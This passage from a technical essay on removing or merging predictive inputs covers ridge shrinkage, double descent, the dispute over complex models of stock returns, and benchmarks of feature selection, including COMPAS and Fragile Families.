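Bonetti and colleagues derived a condition for when it pays to replace two inputs with their average. Suppose the outcome is *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* plus noise, and the inputs are standardized with a correlation of ρ. We can rewrite the weighted sum as

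(*w₁* + *w₂*) × average + ½(*w₁* − *w₂*) × (*x₁* − *x₂*)

A regression on the average can capture the first term but misses the second, which has a variance of ½(1 − ρ)(*w₁* − *w₂*)². In return, there is one less coefficient to estimate, which saves *s*/(*n* − 1). Averaging therefore lowers the expected error when

½(1 − ρ)(*w₁* − *w₂*)² < *s*/(*n* − 1)

Removing inputs is most likely to raise accuracy when the inputs are highly correlated, their coefficients are similar, the data are noisy or there are few cases.

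The earlier formula for a physics mark, 3*x₁* + *x₂*, had quite different coefficients for two inputs with a correlation of 0.8. Replacing the two inputs with their average loses information, which adds 0.4 to the mean squared error. In a class of 101 students, averaging would improve accuracy overall only if the noise variance were above 40, nearly three times the variance that the two marks explain. If the coefficients were 2.1 and 1.9 instead, the lost information would add only 0.004, and a noise variance above 0.4 would be enough. High correlation alone is therefore not enough reason to merge inputs.

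When there are other inputs, the exact condition also depends on how the two inputs correlate with them. The algorithm simplifies this by assuming that both have the same correlation with the other inputs. Bonetti and colleagues tested the algorithm on four real datasets, including the earlier climate data (Climate II), and compared it with PCA and the screening method above. The table gives the R squared of a linear regression on test data.

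| Dataset | Cases | Inputs | All inputs | PCA | Screening, then PCA | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 1,649 | 18 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Finance | 1,299 | 75 | −1.44 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Climate I | 1,038 | 136 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Climate II | 981 | 1,991 | −1.40 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Removing inputs made little difference on the dataset with 18 inputs but helped greatly on the other three. The finance result is worse than *s* × *p*/*n* can explain. With 75 inputs and about 860 training cases, estimation should add error equal to only about 9% of the noise variance. Perhaps the test cases had combinations of inputs unlike those in the training data, so the errors in correlated coefficients no longer cancelled.

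### Keeping every input and shrinking the coefficients

Those comparisons left out the main rival to reduction, which is to keep every input and shrink the coefficients. Ridge regression does this with the penalty on squared coefficients described earlier. When the inputs are standardized and uncorrelated, it multiplies every coefficient by the same factor *c*, which lies between 0 and 1. Each input then adds

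(1 − *c*)²β² + *c*² × *s*/*n*

to the error. Dropping the input means setting *c* to 0, and ordinary regression sets it to 1. The best value is always somewhere in between, at β² ÷ (β² + *s*/*n*). The table applies this to the twenty weak inputs.

| Training cases | Added error if we keep all twenty | Added error if we drop all twenty | Added error with the best shrinkage | Best *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
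| 100 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.71 |

Shrinking beats both alternatives at every sample size, although its advantage over dropping is small with 100 cases. In practice, developers don't know the best *c*, so they usually estimate it by cross-validation, which means fitting the model to part of the training data, scoring it on the rest, and repeating for different penalties.

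The example also favors ridge regression because all the inputs are equally weak. Suppose instead that one input has a coefficient of 0.22 and the other nineteen have coefficients of zero, which leaves the total signal the same. With 100 cases, a model that uses only the right input has an added error of 0.01, while ridge regression still has 0.04. But the modeler has to find that input first, and picking the one with the largest estimated coefficient would succeed only slightly more than half the time.

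Dropping inputs therefore suits problems with a few strong ones, while shrinking their coefficients suits problems with many weak ones. Predicting stock returns seems to be the second kind of problem. In *Is sophistication a panacea?*, Laguerre (2026) notes that models rarely explain more than 5% of the variation in returns. The paper also cites a recent result that, when signals are this weak, the lasso fails to extract them and ridge regression beats a forecast of zero only with a substantial penalty.

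Shrinking also makes a model simpler in a statistical sense. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, measure complexity by effective degrees of freedom, which is how strongly the fitted values respond to the training data. For uncorrelated inputs, this is the sum of the shrinkage factors, plus one for the constant. With 100 cases, the best ridge model for the twenty weak inputs has 5 effective degrees of freedom, so it is about as flexible as an ordinary regression on four inputs. But a reader still has to interpret twenty coefficients, and someone still has to measure all twenty inputs. If accuracy is the only goal, overfitting is a weak reason to remove inputs, because shrinkage can control it without removing any.

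### More inputs than training cases

The formula *s* × *p*/*n* applies when new cases repeat the input values of the training cases. If their inputs are instead drawn afresh, and are uncorrelated and normally distributed, the error added by estimating the coefficients is about *s* × *p*/(*n* − *p*). The two formulas nearly agree when *p* is small compared with *n*, but the second grows without limit as *p* approaches *n*. A regression with as many inputs as cases fits the training data perfectly, including the noise, and its coefficients can be very large.

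Beyond that point, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit perfectly. The usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares, which ridge regression approaches as its penalty shrinks to zero. The cost of noise then falls again, to about *s* × *n*/(*p* − *n*). With 100 cases and *s* = 1, the figures are:

| Inputs | 20 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 500 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
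| Error added by noise | 0.25 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

This pattern, in which the error spikes and then falls a second time, is called double descent. *The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025) explains it by the fact that more inputs give more ways to fit the training data exactly, so the smallest solution, measured by the sum of squared coefficients, gets smaller. For example, if there is one training case and its outcome and inputs all equal 1, a single input needs a coefficient of 1, but ten inputs can have coefficients of 0.1 each, which lowers the sum of squares from 1 to 0.1. Adding inputs therefore shrinks the coefficients even without an explicit penalty.

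The signal shrinks along with the noise. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the smallest solution captures on average only *n*/*p* of the signal, which is 20% with 500 inputs and 1% with 10,000. The second descent then ends close to the error of a model that always predicts the average. A large model can do much better than this if its inputs are correlated and the outcome depends mostly on their leading components, or if the extra inputs let it represent a relationship that a small model can't. Kelly points out that the best image and text models have enormous numbers of parameters and fit their training data exactly. A second descent can occur in either case, so it is important to compare the model with a simple average.

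### The "virtue of complexity" in predicting stock returns

The best-known dispute over this question concerns the US stock market. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argue that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. They turned 15 monthly predictors, such as inflation, interest rates and the previous month's return, into as many as 12,000 inputs, each the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the 15. They trained their most striking model on only the previous 12 months of data and used its forecast to decide how much to invest in the market the next month.

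The strategy's Sharpe ratio (its average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its volatility) rose with the number of derived inputs and reached about 0.4 a year. Kelly advises analysts to use as many derived inputs as they can compute, reasoning that a small model is better only if it has the right form and that no model of the market ever does. In theory, too, the Sharpe ratio rises with complexity when the model omits part of the true signal but falls when the model contains all of it, as 양 (2025) explains in *Virtue of Complexity*, a set of slides on the debate.

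These results are an argument against shortening a model's formula to make it readable. All 12,000 derived inputs come from the same 15 measurements, so the results don't support collecting more data on every case, and Kelly warns that they are "not license to add arbitrary predictors".

*Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) gives a simpler explanation for the results. When a regression of this kind has more inputs than training cases, its forecast is always a weighted average of past outcomes. Here, those outcomes are the last 12 monthly returns, and the weights depend on how similar each month's predictors were to the current ones. With thousands of random sines and cosines, that similarity is roughly exp(−2*d*²), where *d* is the distance between the two months' predictor values. The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 1.

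Most of the predictors change slowly, so the most recent months are the most similar to the current one and get the largest weights. The model therefore invests more after recent gains, a strategy called momentum. When the predictors are volatile, all past months are less similar to the current one, so the weights shrink and the strategy takes smaller positions. Nagel concludes that the model produces momentum with a volatility adjustment whether or not the training data support it, and that this strategy happened to do well historically.

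Nagel tested this explanation in three ways:

- A hand-written momentum rule accounted for about two-thirds of the strategy's return beyond what its exposure to the market explains. The *t*-statistic of that extra return fell from 2.42 to 0.95, well below the usual threshold for significance.
- In artificial data where gains tended to be followed by losses, the model still bet on momentum and lost money.
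- When Nagel replaced the predictors with versions that had lost most of their predictive content but kept their persistence and volatility, the strategy earned nearly the same extra return.

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the recent challenges have little bearing on the original theory or findings. According to 양's summary, they report that the predictive power disappears when they use fake predictors with the same persistence and correlations as the real ones, which conflicts with Nagel's third test. They also say there is no reason to expect a model to find the same pattern after only the returns are changed. This reply is weaker because the model was retrained on the changed returns and still bet in the wrong direction.

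Kelly and Malamud also respond to two other criticisms. The first is that simple models do better if they include a constant and if analysts average the forecasts from many random draws before scoring them. They reply that an average of many simple models is itself a complex model. The second is that measurement error in the predictors can make complexity harmful. They reply that enough noise will ruin any model.

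Guo and colleagues later repeated the analysis with a constant in the regression, so that the model could default to predicting the average return of the past 12 months. Even with 12,000 derived inputs, it did not predict better than that average. Its R squared relative to the average was −0.01, both without a penalty and with one chosen by cross-validation. Cross-validation picked the largest available penalty in 48% of months, and the median model had only about 2.5 effective degrees of freedom, including the constant. Guo and colleagues also gave the model predictors from randomly chosen periods. About two-thirds of these mismatched versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the real one, which supports Nagel's position in the dispute over fake predictors.

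The 12-month average is also an easy benchmark to beat. By the formula at the start of this section, estimating one average from 12 months adds *s*/12, or about 8% of the variance of monthly returns. Forecasting zero every month would add only about 2%, assuming returns are independent and the market's Sharpe ratio is about 0.5 a year. A model that can't beat the 12-month average has therefore probably learned very little from its predictors.

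Returns may still be predictable, since a real signal may be too weak to learn from so few cases. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) presents a way to estimate a lower bound on true predictability, using up to 20,000 random features. Laguerre finds that random-feature models can beat a forecast of zero if the penalty is large enough. The required penalty rises as the signal gets weaker, and a relationship that changes over time makes the zero forecast harder to beat. A strategy based on this minimum penalty outperformed one that bets on short-term reversals.

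The dispute also matters for interpretability, because Nagel's momentum rule is easy to understand and reproduces most of what the 12,000-input model does. The rule gives last month's return a weight of 12/78, the month before 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the total by the average recent variance of the predictors and multiplies by a constant. Kelly and Malamud describe this rule as a distillation of the complex model. On that view, the complex model was useful for discovering the strategy, even if an investor could now follow it without the model.

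## How much accuracy do current models lose when inputs are removed?

In theory, removing inputs can raise or lower accuracy. Three benchmarks from 2026 measure the effect on current models using real tables. A model that keeps all its inputs is usually the most accurate or close to it, but the loss from removing some of them ranges from almost nothing to most of what the model had learned.

### Fifteen selection methods on 71 datasets

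The largest of the three is SelectArena, which Schäfer and colleagues released in October 2026. They screened 368 datasets and kept 71, all from real applications, with between 10 and 22,215 inputs. Fifteen methods then chose inputs from each dataset, and five kinds of model made predictions from each choice:

- a linear model
- a random forest
- LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it
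- RealMLP, a neural network
- TabICLv2, a tabular foundation model, which is a neural network that developers pretrain on many tables so that it can predict on a new one from example rows, without further training

The benchmark tested each method at five limits on the number of inputs. For datasets with up to 100 inputs, the limits ranged from one-sixth to five-sixths of the inputs. The limits were proportionally much tighter for larger datasets, such as 5, 24, 113, 542 and about 2,600 for a dataset with 12,600 genes. With three repeats of each test, the benchmark took 79,875 runs.

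Schäfer and colleagues compared each method with a random choice of the same number of inputs. If a model has an error of 10 with randomly chosen inputs and 8 with the inputs a method selects, the method's gain is 20%. They also gave each method an Elo rating, as in chess, based on how often it beat the others. A method rated 150 points above another is expected to beat it about 70% of the time.

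The last two columns of the table describe the lists of chosen inputs. Stability is the chance-corrected measure described earlier, where 1 means that a method always picks the same inputs. For the final column, Schäfer and colleagues added one input of random numbers for every two real inputs and recorded the share of chosen inputs that were real. Picking at random should score about 67%.

| Method | Elo | Gain over random choice | Seconds per 1,000 inputs | Stability | Real inputs among those chosen |
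|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest importance | 1306 | 26.2% | 45 | 0.54 | 77% |
| Decision tree importance | 1262 | 23.8% | 16 | 0.43 | 71% |
| Elastic net | 1249 | 21.9% | 2,401 | 0.44 | 85% |
| Mutual information | 1246 | 23.8% | 51 | 0.65 | 88% |
| F-test | 1227 | 22.8% | 0.8 | 0.68 | 92% |
| Lasso | 1224 | 20.9% | 2,371 | 0.37 | 84% |
| Markov blanket | 1218 | 21.2% | 21 | 0.44 | 62% |
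| ReliefF | 1196 | 18.6% | 24,443 | 0.60 | 84% |
| mRMR | 1192 | 21.7% | 57 | 0.59 | 75% |
| Gain ratio | 1182 | 19.5% | 14 | 0.65 | 91% |
| Forward selection | 1177 | 18.2% | 27,903 | 0.28 | 78% |
| Backward elimination | 1167 | 11.4% | 27,019 | 0.24 | 73% |
| Leave-one-out | 1150 | 13.0% | 6,305 | 0.17 | 73% |
| Random choice | 1000 | 0% | under 0.1 | 0.00 | 68% |
| Laplacian score | 965 | −18.6% | 5 | 0.66 | 88% |

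Random forest importance, which adds up how much each input improves the splits in a forest's trees, gave the most accurate predictions, but the top 13 methods were close. Only five pairs of them differed significantly, and none did at the smallest budget. Based on the Elo ratings, even a random choice would beat random forest importance about 15% of the time.

The F-test is a filter that ranks inputs. In classification, it divides the variance between classes by the variance within them, and in regression, it uses the strength of each input's correlation with the outcome. It was nearly 60 times faster than random forest importance and scored best for stability and noise rejection, while its predictions were only slightly less accurate. Schäfer and colleagues therefore call it the most balanced choice and recommend it where interpretability matters.

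That recommendation needs qualification. Like the filters in the gene studies, the F-test is stable partly because it keeps near-duplicates. The noise test also suits the F-test, because the added columns were unrelated to the outcome and to every real input. Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge that noise in practice is harder to handle. Their test also counts every original input as a correct choice, even if it is useless. No readers took part, so the results show which lists are repeatable but not which ones people understand.

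Accuracy would be a worse guide for someone who wants to read the list of chosen inputs. When Schäfer and colleagues added as many noise columns as there were real inputs, about a third of the inputs that random forest importance chose were noise, probably because trees can split a continuous column in many places, so some split will look useful by chance. A model such as LightGBM can largely ignore a few noise columns, but a person reading the list might look for meaning in them. By contrast, the Laplacian score produced stable lists that gave worse predictions than random ones, because it ignores the outcome and selects inputs only for having similar values in similar cases.

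The methods that search through many subsets did badly, partly because each had only an hour. Backward elimination ran out of time in 47% of runs, usually before it had removed enough inputs, and the benchmark then removed more at random to meet the limit. When Schäfer and colleagues skipped the random removal in a smaller rerun, backward elimination's gain rose from 10% to 28%, and it moved from twelfth place to first. It did so by keeping more inputs than the limit allowed, which suggests that even the best subsets within the limit omitted useful information.

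The type of model made less difference than the choice of inputs. A given method's gain varied by at most 5.4 percentage points across the five models, while the gains of different methods varied by 15.8 points with TabICLv2. Even a strong pretrained model can't recover information that the selection removed. Selection methods also showed no sign of working best with similar models. Random forest importance, for example, gained most with TabICLv2, not with a random forest.

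### Comparisons with the full set of inputs

Gains over random choice show how much the choice of inputs matters. Measuring the accuracy lost by removing inputs requires a comparison with a model that has all of them. Memar, Wang and Agah (2026) made this comparison in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* while testing whether language models can select inputs.

Their language models received the name of each input and a summary of its values, such as the average and range, but no individual rows. The models therefore could not calculate how an input relates to the outcome and had to rely on general knowledge. For example, a language model might keep "years of education" in a table about income because education and income usually go together.

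The table gives average results on six datasets with 13 to 80 inputs. The predictions came from XGBoost, another model built from many small trees. Qwen and Llama are language models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Who or what chose the inputs | Share kept | AUC (three classification tasks) | R squared (three regression tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all inputs) | 100% | 0.909 | 0.701 |
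| Lasso | 67% | 0.910 | 0.620 |
| Llama | 61% | 0.878 | 0.682 |
| mRMR | 49% | 0.889 | 0.692 |
| XGBoost importance | 49% | 0.897 | 0.689 |
| Boruta (a random forest method) | 38% | 0.899 | 0.662 |
| Qwen | 30% | 0.819 | 0.571 |
| Qwen with two worked examples | 32% | 0.823 | 0.573 |
| Qwen after reinforcement learning, version 1 | 33% | 0.799 | 0.596 |
| Qwen after reinforcement learning, version 2 | 32% | 0.817 | 0.567 |

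Keeping all the inputs gave the best average rank. Removing half of them by XGBoost importance lowered both AUC and R squared by only 0.012, and on some datasets removing inputs slightly improved the results. On data about the progress of Parkinson's disease, for example, mRMR raised R squared from 0.884 to 0.896, while the lasso lowered it to 0.671. The lasso selects inputs by their linear effects, so it probably discarded some whose nonlinear effects XGBoost could have used.

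Qwen's choices were much worse. On a student performance dataset, R squared fell from 0.305 to −0.039, so the model did slightly worse than predicting the average for every student. But the table's comparison is unfair to Qwen, because the statistical methods kept more inputs and saw the test cases when choosing them. Memar and colleagues therefore ran a stricter version in which the lasso, mRMR and XGBoost importance each had to pick about a third of the inputs, as Qwen did, using only the training data. The inputs they picked still generally gave better predictions than those picked by the Qwen selectors.

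Reinforcement learning that rewarded Qwen for accurate predictions from short lists of inputs changed which inputs it chose but did not consistently improve its choices. The names of the inputs mattered more. When Memar and colleagues replaced the names with meaningless codes and kept the number of chosen inputs the same, the average R squared fell by 0.20. When they swapped the names among the inputs, it fell by 0.16. The effects on classification were much smaller, with AUC falling by about 0.02 and 0.01 respectively.

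Language models might be most useful when there are too few rows for statistical selection, but these experiments did not test that. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best language models of late 2026. A current model might well narrow the gap, since Llama did better than the much smaller Qwen, although Llama also kept twice as many inputs.

### Pretrained models gain little from transformed inputs

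Strong models such as TabICLv2 and its rival TabPFN may no longer need anyone to prepare their inputs. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this with successive versions of both in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?* They applied 26 transformations, including PCA and three ways of dropping inputs, to 13 datasets. Each result is the median over 30 splits of the data into training and test cases.

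Each dataset's gain is the improvement from whichever transformation worked best on it. Classification gains are in points of macro-F1, which averages a model's scores on each class so that rare classes count as much as common ones. The median gain in classification fell from 1.21 points with the first version of TabPFN to 0.25 with the third. In regression, the best transformation lowered the RMSE by 2.06% with the second version but by only 0.19% with the third. Between the two versions of TabICL, the classification gain fell from 0.73 points to 0.10.

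These figures are biased in favor of the transformations, because Wu and colleagues picked the best one after seeing the test results. Even if all 26 were useless, the best would often appear to help by luck. The typical transformation did not improve predictions with any version of either model.

Reducing the inputs gave no better results. With the latest TabPFN, PCA and the dropping methods taken together had a median effect of zero in classification and raised RMSE by 0.93% in regression. None of the 20 combinations of method and regression dataset improved on the original inputs. The results for TabICLv2 were almost the same, with RMSE rising by 0.83% and again none of the 20 combinations improving on the original inputs.

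The effect of removing inputs on accuracy varies a lot between datasets, as in these four results for the latest TabPFN. Lower RMSE and higher macro-F1 are better. "Selection" here means using the outcome to decide which inputs to keep.

| Dataset | Inputs | Score | All inputs | PCA | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | 5 | RMSE | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.99 |
| Prices of used Fiat 500s | 7 | RMSE | 714 | 718 | 723 |
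| Steel annealing | 38 | macro-F1 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| Blood donation | 4 | macro-F1 | 62.9 | 63.9 | 50.5 |

Selection nearly doubled the error on the wing data, which has only five inputs, all of them apparently needed. Another method, which drops the inputs that vary least, did even worse, with an RMSE of 2.67. This is probably because two of the inputs are lengths in meters, so their values are small and vary little numerically, even though they affect the noise. PCA helped on the blood donation data with all seven versions of the two models, but only by about half a point to a point.

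The datasets are small, with 748 to 1,538 rows and 4 to 41 inputs. Wu and colleagues chose them because these models are meant to excel on small tables. But little can be removed from a table with five inputs, so the study provides little evidence about tables with thousands of inputs, where removing some could help most.

Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models find more of the structure in the original table by themselves. More data could still help. Wu and colleagues tested this on three of the datasets by adding rows from related datasets. The added rows clearly improved TabPFN's predictions on the wing data, but the effects on the other two were smaller and less consistent.

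### Four predictors against thousands

Two well-known cases seem to show that removing nearly all of a model's inputs barely reduces its accuracy. The first is the Fragile Families Challenge, a scientific competition based on a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

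*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) compared 160 teams' predictions of six life outcomes with those of a simple regression on four predictors. Three described the mother at the child's birth: her race or ethnicity, education and marital status. The fourth was the outcome being predicted, or a closely related measure, at age nine. The best entries had an R squared of about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than the four-predictor model.

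The other 12,900 or so variables may have contained information that nobody could extract from only 2,121 training families. By the formula from the last section, fitting 100 extra coefficients to that many cases adds error equal to about 5% of the noise variance. For an outcome with an R squared of 0.05, that error would cancel out roughly everything a model could learn. The four predictors were also likely to be strong ones, since an expert had picked them and an earlier value of an outcome is often the best single predictor of a later one.

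Later work tried to separate these explanations. Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They divided prediction error into error that no model could remove with the given inputs, for example because a decisive event happened after age nine, and error from learning from limited data. They concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

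Much larger datasets can still make detailed inputs worthwhile. In 2023 Germans Savcisens and colleagues described life2vec, a model trained on Danish national registers covering millions of people. It used sequences of events such as jobs and hospital visits, and predicted early death more accurately than simpler models. Death is a different outcome from school grades, so this doesn't show that the Fragile Families teams would have succeeded with data on more children.

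### Two inputs to predict reoffending

The second case is COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested it on 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS was 65.4% accurate at predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years. A logistic regression, a linear model adapted for classification, was 66.8% accurate with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions.

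Dressel and Farid described COMPAS as using up to 137 inputs, which made the result look dramatic. The company behind COMPAS replied that most of those items assess a defendant's needs and that the risk score uses only six. Dressel and Farid also fitted their model to defendants from Broward County itself, an advantage COMPAS did not have.

Their other comparison is more informative about removing inputs, because it used the same kind of model and the same defendants. A logistic regression with seven inputs, including sex and the current charge, scored 66.6%, so removing five of them did not measurably reduce accuracy. But all of these models were weak. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have scored about 55%, because that share of the defendants in the data had not been arrested again.

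ProPublica's COMPAS dataset also included too many reoffenders, as Matias Barenstein showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). Correcting the error lowered the reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. COMPAS's accuracy barely changed, but the accuracy of predicting that nobody reoffends rose to about 64%, which leaves very little room for any set of inputs to improve on that baseline.

Dressel and Farid also found that people recruited online predicted about as well as COMPAS from a short description of each defendant. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated this experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got similar results under similar conditions. But algorithms beat people on three other datasets, and also when both had a richer set of risk factors. The success of a two-input model in Broward County is therefore weak evidence that courts everywhere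 could discard the other information.

### Where the losses were small and where they were large

The effect of removing inputs varies between datasets in the scores that Schäfer and colleagues list. The table shows LightGBM's scores on six tasks as it receives more inputs, selected by random forest importance, with the number of inputs in parentheses. The largest selection is the closest available substitute for the full set, but it leaves out more than half of the inputs for tasks that have more than 100.

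| Task | All inputs in the data | Score | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of leukemia | 7,071 | AUC | 0.990 (5) | 1.000 (85) | 0.997 (about 1,600) |
| Company bankruptcy | 64 | AUC | 0.947 (11) | 0.953 (32) | 0.954 (54) |
| Bank customers' transactions | 600 | AUC | 0.632 (3) | 0.785 (25) | 0.895 (207) |
| Temperature at which a material superconducts | 82 | RMSE | 9.71 (14) | 9.42 (41) | 9.33 (69) |
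| Wine quality | 12 | RMSE | 0.736 (2) | 0.660 (6) | 0.630 (10) |
| Size of insurance claims | 130 | RMSE | 0.667 (3) | 0.587 (12) | 0.545 (58) |

Models lost little accuracy when a few inputs contained most of the predictive information. Five genes were enough to tell two types of leukemia apart almost perfectly, though with only 72 patients the test sets were tiny. The choice of genes mattered, since five random ones gave an AUC of 0.714.

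Redundancy among the inputs also kept accuracy losses small, and the choice of which inputs to keep then hardly mattered. On the superconductor data, a model using 14 randomly chosen inputs had an RMSE of 9.75, almost the same as one using the 14 selected by random forest importance. Many inputs in that dataset are different summaries of the same few properties, such as the average and the range of the atomic masses of a material's elements.

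Removing inputs also looks harmless when they predict very little. On a charity-donation dataset, LightGBM's error stayed between 0.596 and 0.598 for almost every method and budget. The reoffending data and most of the Fragile Families outcomes are probably closer to this case than to the leukemia data, so they are poor evidence that a few inputs are enough in general.

Models lost a lot of accuracy when many inputs each contributed a little and there were enough cases to learn from all of them. The bank data has 200,000 customers, so even a very weak input can be worth keeping. Cutting the inputs from 207 to 25 lowered the AUC from 0.895 to 0.785, and 25 is still more than most people can take in at once. Similarly, on the insurance data, which has 188,318 claims, RMSE was 22% higher with 3 inputs than with 58.

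Removing inputs can reduce accuracy even when a dataset has few to begin with. On the wine data, using two of the 12 inputs gave an RMSE 17% higher than using ten, and the wing data lost far more accuracy when some of its five inputs were removed. The loss can also depend on how the inputs are chosen. On a dataset about bank customers who close their accounts, LightGBM had an AUC of 0.741 with two inputs chosen by random forest importance, but 0.816 with two chosen by mutual information. With nine of the ten inputs, both methods reached about 0.864. Someone who had tried only random forest importance would have greatly overestimated how much accuracy is lost by using only two inputs.

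## Does reducing inputs help classification more than regression?

The accuracy lost by removing inputs varies widely between datasets, so a rule for predicting it would be useful. Based on 14 datasets, Merritt and Christensen tentatively suggested that merging inputs tends to help models that predict a category more than models that predict a number. An older theoretical argument for this rule has a firmer basis but supports a narrower conclusion.

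### The fourteen datasets

Merritt and Christensen chose seven classification and seven regression datasets, all tables with more than 10 inputs and more than 100 cases. They merged the inputs in four ways described earlier: PCA, ICA, exploratory graph analysis (EGA), which merges clusters of inputs, and unique variable analysis (UVA), which merges only near-duplicates. They then trained four kinds of model on each reduced version of the data and on the original inputs: a penalized linear model, a random forest, a support vector machine and XGBoost. Five rounds of cross-validation gave 700 scores for classification and 700 for regression.

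Across the classification datasets, PCA was significantly more accurate than no reduction. The effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.37, meaning the average scores differed by 0.37 times their typical spread. The other three methods did not differ significantly from no reduction. In regression, no reduction gave the best single result on four of the seven datasets, but ICA had the lowest error overall, significantly lower than no reduction (*d* = 0.35). This does not fit the proposed rule.

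The table gives the results for each dataset. The last two columns list the methods whose results, averaged over the four kinds of model, differed significantly from those with no reduction.

| Task | Dataset | Best score | Reached with | Better than no reduction | Worse than no reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (accuracy) | Breast cancer | 97.0% | EGA, UVA | – | – |
| | Divorce | 100% | several, including none | ICA | – |
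| | Heart disease | 99.3% | PCA, UVA | PCA, ICA, EGA | – |
| | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.2% | ICA | – | PCA, ICA, EGA |
| | Emotion in music | 100% | EGA | PCA, ICA, EGA | – |
| | Objectivity of sports articles | 100% | several, including none | PCA, ICA, EGA | – |
| | Wine | 100% | several, including none | – | UVA |
| Regression (RMSE) | Blog feedback | 38.3 | UVA | – | – |
| | Crime | 0.138 | none | – | PCA, ICA |
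| | Facebook posts | 2.15 | ICA | ICA | – |
| | Online news | 11,023 | none | – | – |
| | Parkinson's disease | 3.68 | UVA | – | PCA, EGA |
| | Skill at a video game | 0.994 | none | – | UVA |
| | Superconductors | 12.7 | none | – | ICA |

The best results for blogs, news and Parkinson's disease all came from the lasso, which drops inputs on its own. "No reduction" in the news row therefore means only that nobody merged the inputs before using the lasso.

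### One dataset behind the regression average

The overall regression result is unreliable because Merritt and Christensen pooled raw RMSE across datasets whose outcomes are in different units. The best RMSE values range from 0.138 to about 11,023, so a dataset with large errors can outweigh all the others.

The pooled effects seem to come mostly from the Facebook data. On that dataset, ICA beat no reduction by 1.19, EGA by 1.77, PCA by 1.90 and UVA by 1.93. The pooled effects are 0.35, 0.53, 0.56 and 0.57, each 0.29 or 0.30 times the corresponding Facebook effect. We would expect such a constant ratio if the other six datasets contributed almost nothing.

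We can recompute the averages from the published effect sizes, counting each dataset once and treating the few missing effects as zero. ICA then makes regression worse by about 0.35. PCA improves classification by about 0.5 and makes regression worse by about 0.8. EGA is an exception because its gains on three classification datasets do not make up for its loss on the handwritten digits (*d* = 5.26). For PCA and ICA, however, the individual datasets support the rule better than the pooled analysis does.

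### Reasons to doubt the comparison

The 700 scores per task are not independent, because if merging suits the heart disease data, it will probably help several models in several rounds. Li (2008), in *Statistics and Tests for Comparison of Classifiers*, points out that the sample size in a comparison across datasets is the number of datasets, which here is seven per task. Demšar, in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends the Friedman test for comparing several methods. It ranks the methods within each dataset, which also solves the problem of different units.

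The classification and regression datasets also differ in ways other than the task. If the classification datasets happened to contain more redundant inputs, merging inputs would have helped on them for that reason alone.

At least one method reached 100% accuracy on four of the classification datasets, which leaves little room for the best models to differ. On the sports articles, XGBoost scored 100% with or without reduction, so the average gain came from the other models. Whether an article is objective is partly a matter of opinion, so a perfect score also suggests that one of the inputs may have revealed the label.

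Merritt and Christensen appear to have merged the inputs before separating the training and test cases. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised pre-processing*, show that this can bias the test score substantially even when the merging ignores the outcome, a case many statisticians consider safe. The direction of the bias depends on the data, the transformation, the model and the sample sizes, so it is unclear whether the bias favored merging here.

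Merritt and Christensen also looked for a link between a dataset's size and the benefit of merging. In classification, EGA appeared to do better relative to no reduction as the numbers of inputs and cases grew, but the pattern disappeared when they left out the handwritten digits, by far the largest dataset. They also failed to reproduce an earlier finding that PCA helps more when there are many inputs.

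Other studies disagree on whether reducing inputs helps classification more than regression. Wu and colleagues found that reduction typically harmed the latest TabPFN slightly in regression and not at all in classification. But Virgolin and colleagues' short formulas helped support vector machines more often in regression than in classification.

### Why a label can survive a worse probability

Most classifiers estimate the probability of each class and predict the most likely one. Suppose a borrower has a 90% chance of repaying, and a model with fewer inputs estimates 60%. Both are above 50%, so the prediction is still "repays" and the classifier's accuracy is unchanged, even though the estimated probability has a squared error of (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. Regression has no such threshold, so any change in a prediction changes the error.

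Nowak (2009), in *Plug-in Rules and the Histogram Classifier*, a set of lecture notes, proves a limit on how much accuracy a bad estimate can cost when there are two classes:

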